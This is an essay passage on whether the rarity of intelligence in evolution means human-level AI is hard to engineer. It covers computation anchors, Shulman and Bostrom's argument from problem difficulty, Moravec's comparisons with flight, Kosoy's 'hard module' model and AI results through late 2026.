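The anchor looks like a poor prediction of how much computation AI needs. Models trained with the equivalent of 100 seconds of evolution's computation already do work that takes skilled people hours or days. A reader of Erdil's post argued in 2022 that the success of such training justified discarding the anchor. Erdil answered that Cotra had used it as an upper limit, not a central estimate, and that ten years of progress was not strong evidence against a requirement of around 10^40 FLOP. The last few human abilities could still turn out to need far more computation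 than the rest, but that becomes harder to believe as models gain more abilities with so little computation.

The anchor remains untested as an upper limit, because no training run has come close to it. An error large enough to ruin it as a prediction would still make little difference to its use as a limit. Suppose someone thinks human-level AI needs between 10^27 and 10^41 FLOP, with every order of magnitude in that range equally likely. They would give the next tenfold increase about a 7% chance of being enough. If they allowed for planetary luck by raising the limit by a factor of a million, that chance would fall only to 5%. For the limit to become worthless, *N* would have to be astronomically large, with nearly all of the luck in the evolution of the early nervous system or of some unseen trait of our own lineage.

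## Whether rarity in evolution means difficulty for engineers

Engineers don't have to repeat evolution's search, so we can set computation aside and ask how hard a mind is to design. If natural selection produced intelligence without planning, people who can plan ought to be able to produce it too.

Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, gave an early version of this argument, reasoning that if something has evolved, designing an equally good version can't be impossibly hard. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reduced the argument to two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do that, we can probably do it too, within centuries. Because a critic might reply that evolution needed enormous luck, Chalmers reworded the premises to say that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously", which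 rules out extraordinary luck. But the reworded claim about evolution is itself open to doubt, because we can't tell from our own existence how lucky evolution was.

Shulman and Bostrom set out the steps more fully and called the result the *argument from problem difficulty*:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, doing so was not hard for evolution.
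3. If it was not hard for evolution, producing human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.
5. Therefore, engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before long.

Octopuses, crows and the timing of evolution are evidence about premise 2. Premise 3 applies the result to engineering, and Shulman and Bostrom say it needs separate support, such as confidence that AI researchers will keep finding clever methods. But someone confident enough of that doesn't need the argument, because they would expect engineers to succeed even if evolution had needed extraordinary luck. The argument is most useful to people who think engineers are about as good as natural selection at finding designs, or somewhat better.

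Someone who rejects premise 2 can answer this argument for AI. To make an argument against AI, they would also have to show that whatever is hard for evolution is hard for engineers.

### Wheels and bacteria

How common something is in nature is a poor guide to how easily people can build it.

| | Easy for engineers | Hard for engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Common in nature | Lenses, pumps | Machines that copy themselves from raw materials |
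| Rare or absent in nature | Wheels, radios | Fusion power stations |

Many bacteria swim by spinning a tail on a shaft, so rotating parts can evolve, but no animal rolls along on wheels. A living wheel would need a blood supply, and blood vessels can't cross a joint that keeps turning in the same direction. Half a wheel would be useless, so selection couldn't build one through small improvements. Wheels also need fairly flat, hard ground. Even craftsmen in ancient Mexico, who put wheels on small clay animals, don't seem to have built carts, perhaps because they had no large animals to pull them.

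Human-level intelligence may be rare for similar reasons, such as the energy a large brain needs and the loss of fitness in the early stages of evolving cumulative culture. Neither would stop an engineer, who can take megawatts from the grid and spend years on a machine before it does anything useful. The rarity of intelligence is evidence of difficulty for engineers only if it is due to a shortage of workable designs.

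Moravec also argued that if our technology can't build something, we shouldn't expect to find it in nature. This is the opposite mistake. Some bacteria copy themselves in 20 minutes, but nobody has built a machine that can make a complete copy of itself from simple raw materials.

In the 1970s, programs could play good amateur chess and do algebra, but seeing, hearing and common sense were proving the hardest abilities to automate. Animals had been seeing for about half a billion years, while only humans did algebra. People later called this pattern *Moravec's paradox*. Moravec thought it arose because selection has had a very long time to perfect sight and movement but very little to work on abstract reasoning. If he is right, a recent and rare ability may be easy to build partly because evolution has not had time to make it very good.

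### What aircraft show

Moravec compared AI to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that flight was possible long before people managed it. Early designers struggled mainly because their engines were too weak for their weight. Once they had enough power, they could get a crude aircraft into the air and improve it by experiment, and within a few decades aircraft far outperformed birds. Moravec thought AI was held back by a similar lack of power, with computers 100,000 to a million times too slow.

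But evolution produced flight at least four times and human-level intelligence only once. Observers could also have existed without flight, just as they could have without sonar, so flight is better evidence than our own intelligence of what evolves easily. The comparison between flight and intelligence holds only in that our intelligence proves matter can be arranged to think, however lucky evolution was.

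The history of flight also supports Yudkowsky's point that knowing something is possible doesn't tell us when someone will build it. People watched birds for thousands of years before the Wright brothers flew in 1903. The brothers could measure a wing's lift in a wind tunnel, whereas researchers still disagree about how to define intelligence. A jet can cross an ocean faster than any bird, but it can't land on a twig, feed itself or reproduce. Machines could similarly surpass us at some kinds of thinking long before they match us at others.

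The comparison also doesn't settle whether AI lacked computing power or ideas. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), from the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, expresses doubt that the ideas of the time would be enough even with a billion times the computing power. The commenter also thought the computers of 1976 might reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough. In 2010 Chalmers likewise considered software the main obstacle and would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

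A single high-end AI chip now performs roughly a billion times as many operations per second as the computer Moravec used. AI improved enormously as chips approached that speed, but researchers had also switched from writing rules by hand to training large neural networks. Both sides were partly right, because much of the progress needed new ideas, but many of those ideas would have been useless, or impossible to test, on slow machines.

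### From chimpanzees to humans

Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees about six to eight million years ago. Whatever separates a human mind from a chimpanzee's had to evolve in that time, which limits how much new design it can contain.

Seven million years is about 280,000 generations. In 1957 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane estimated that selection could replace one version of a gene with a better one about once every 300 generations. At that rate, our lineage had time for about 900 such replacements, and many of them must have gone into upright walking, diet, skin and resistance to disease. Later geneticists showed that selection can act on many genes at once, so the true limit could be several times higher. Even that would be a small number of changes to a brain with tens of billions of neurons.

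One explanation is that most of the change was in size. Suzana Herculano-Houzel argued in 2009 that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. She had found that the number of neurons in primate brains grows roughly in proportion to brain mass. By this rule, a 1.5-kilogram brain should have about 93 billion neurons, and ours has about 86 billion. A chimpanzee has about a third as many. On this view, the basic design evolved long before humans did, and the human brain is mostly a larger version of it. Engineers who had built a system as intelligent as a chimpanzee could then hope to get most of the way to human level by making it bigger.

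Size can't be the whole explanation, though. A 2014 study counted about 37 billion neurons in the neocortex of the long-finned pilot whale, more than twice the usual figure for humans. The whale has no hands and lives in water, so it might be cleverer than its way of life shows, but nothing in its known behaviour suggests a mind twice as powerful as ours.

A small change in how we learn may have mattered as much. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children. The two groups did about equally well on tests of space, quantity and causality, but the children were far better at learning a solution by watching someone else. If that is the main difference, much of what makes adult humans more capable than apes comes from culture, and the part that had to evolve could be small.

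Yudkowsky drew a more alarming conclusion from the same interval. In "Surprised by Brains", an essay from his debate with Hanson and colleagues on the future of AI, he argues that natural selection made modest changes to an ape's brain and produced a species that could reach the Moon. Because the last small improvements had huge effects, he argues, a machine could also go from unimpressive to far beyond us with little warning.

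Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied in 2018 that evolution had not selected for anything like human abilities until very late. Chimpanzees are poor at technology partly because their ancestors gained little from being good at it. Once selection began to favour the relevant abilities, they could have improved steadily, and the change looks sudden only compared with the whole history of life. AI companies want useful machines from the start, so Christiano expected their progress to be smoother. His reply weakens the case for a sudden jump, but he and Yudkowsky both think a fairly simple process could take the last step, so neither gives engineers much reason to expect it to be hard.

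### A small change that is almost impossible to find

A change can be compact and still be very hard to find, just as a password can be short and hard to guess. The difficulty depends on whether a partly correct answer does any good. Moravec made this point about design in general. Suppose a device has 30 switches and works only when all of them are in the right position. Finding the setting could take 2^30, or about a billion, attempts. If we can test the switches in three separate groups of ten, we need at most 3 × 2^10, or 3,072, attempts.

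Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, suggested that part of the human mind might be like the single group of 30. In the mid-2010s, *Computation complexity of AGI design* proposed that intelligence has two parts. An "easy" module, E, can improve gradually under natural selection. A "hard" module, H, contains most of the complexity and does not work until it is nearly complete. In this account, our ape-like ancestors had an early version of E, linked to a crude substitute for H that worked only in a narrow range of situations. H then appeared in one lineage by sheer luck, and selection quickly adapted E to use it, producing *Homo sapiens*.

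Kosoy measures complexity by the length of a program that could produce the module, plus the logarithm of the program's running time. For a module *x*, this is

K(*x*) = the smallest value of L(*p*) + log₂ T(*p*)

where *p* is any program that outputs *x*, L is its length in bits and T is the number of steps it takes. Someone who tried out all possible programs would need roughly 2^K steps to find the module, so every additional bit doubles the search.

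Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived. If each one had tested a different design, together they could have searched through between 100 and 133 bits. A 200-bit module, with no reward for partial success, would turn up on only about one planet in 10^20. Engineers could not find it by blind search either, since the largest AI training runs use around 10^27 operations. Kosoy concluded that people would have to copy H from the human brain, and that building general AI from scratch might be practically impossible.

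In the model, the last step was quick because only the easy part remained once H had appeared. But H must also have appeared soon after our ancestors were ready for it. Kosoy took hands to be the last requirement to be met, dated them to 100 million years ago, and assumed that H could still have appeared up to 600 million years from now. The chance of H appearing in the first 100 million years is then about one in seven, which is not very surprising. If H needed an ape's brain to be of any use, the chance falls to a per cent or two, by the same reasoning that limits hard steps in recent human evolution.

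One reader objected that chimpanzees already have self-awareness, some understanding of other minds and an ability to solve problems, so the hard step should have come earlier. Another pointed out that a problem can be manageable at the size that matters even if it becomes impossibly hard as it grows. Kosoy accepted the second point and was not very confident about where H was, but made one testable claim, that H must lie beyond what the AI software of the time could do.

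### Testing the argument against AI in late 2026

AI can now do several things that no animal except humans ever evolved to do. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis, which is about how prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859.

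Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, rather than as an ordinary paper. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities ran it through several independent checkers and certified that it was correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

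Mathematics has clear right answers, so the Remote Labor Index is a useful comparison. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, which people were paid to do, at least as well as a professional. When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the company's previous best, from Claude Opus 5.5.

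These results count against Kosoy's prediction. Engineers didn't copy the brain's wiring, yet their systems have gone far beyond the software of the mid-2010s in language, mathematics and programming. If those abilities depended on a module that no one could find piece by piece, training should have stalled before reaching them. Instead, neural networks acquired them through a huge number of small adjustments, each slightly improving their predictions or scores. At least one route to these abilities therefore rewards partial success, although it might not have been open to evolution.

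The results also count against the idea that machines will acquire abilities in the order evolution did, reaching the level of a mouse, then a monkey, and only then a person. Proving theorems came very late in evolution but fairly early in AI, as Moravec's experience with chess and algebra would suggest.

An obstacle may still remain. Fable 5.2 falls short of a professional on most of the freelance projects. Those failures may disappear as quickly as the earlier ones did, or some may come from lacking an ability that current methods can't produce. A believer in H could then say that H is that ability, but each time H is redefined this way, it becomes less likely to be what separated humans from apes, since an illiterate human already has far more in common with the people who do those projects than with a chimpanzee.

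### Learning from the human record

The best objection to this test is that AI started from human work, since language models learn from an enormous amount of text and code written by people. Evolution had no such record and had to produce a species that could create one, which it did only once.

The objection fits Kosoy's model quite well. If H exists, human writing is its output, and training a network to predict that writing might copy H without anyone studying the brain. Engineers would then have reached human abilities by imitation, and their success would be little evidence that anyone could have found H without a human example to copy.

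The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how much AI systems rely on human work. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises reporting that Alpöge guided Claude through months of attempts, and quotes a number theorist as saying that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The proof's Lean code builds on Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics that volunteers wrote over many years. Three months earlier, Anthropic had described another of Claude's results in the same area as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas.

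AI also needs far more of this material than a person does. A 13-year-old has heard fewer than about 100 million words, while Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on the equivalent of more than 10 trillion, over 100,000 times as many. People evidently have a way of learning that these models lack. But crows and dolphins can also learn a new task in a few attempts, so quick learning is probably not the ability that evolved only once. Like sight, it seems to be common among animals but hard for engineers to match.

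AI is not unusual in relying on the human record, because people rely on it too. A child who grew up without language or teachers would not prove the Riemann hypothesis. If the decisive human talent is absorbing what others know and adding a little to it, as the experiments with children and chimpanzees suggest, AI systems have acquired a good part of that talent. They have proved theorems that no human had proved, and later systems and people can build on them. But no group of AI systems has built a culture of its own from nothing.

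### Learning without it

Some systems have learned a great deal without human examples. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, starting with random moves. After three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It rediscovered opening sequences that human players had developed over centuries, then abandoned some of them for better ones. This is a small example of a machine building up its own knowledge, although people had given it the rules and a clear definition of winning.

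Researchers have since applied the same approach to reasoning. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model, R1-Zero, by rewarding correct final answers without showing it worked solutions at that stage. Its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to 71%, and it began to check its own work without being taught to. A few months later Andrew Zhao and colleagues had a model invent its own programming problems and learn by attempting them, with a computer checking the answers. The model did as well as similar models that had practised on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people.

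Engineers have automated part of the search for learning rules. In October 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a system that discovered a learning rule from the experience of many simulated agents. On a standard set of 57 Atari video games, agents using this rule outperformed agents using human-designed rules. Evolution similarly shaped how animals learn, but the DeepMind system worked in a much narrower world and with networks that people had designed.

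These examples answer only part of the objection. R1-Zero and the model that set its own problems had both already learned from human text, and the systems that started without it mastered only games. Nobody has yet produced a general intelligence from an untrained network without human data, so we don't know how hard that would be.

People forecasting AI can largely ignore this, because engineers are free to use the existing human record. But it matters for estimating how often intelligence evolves on other planets, since a planet with only clever animals has no such record. Even very capable AI would therefore be weak evidence about how lucky our ancestors were.
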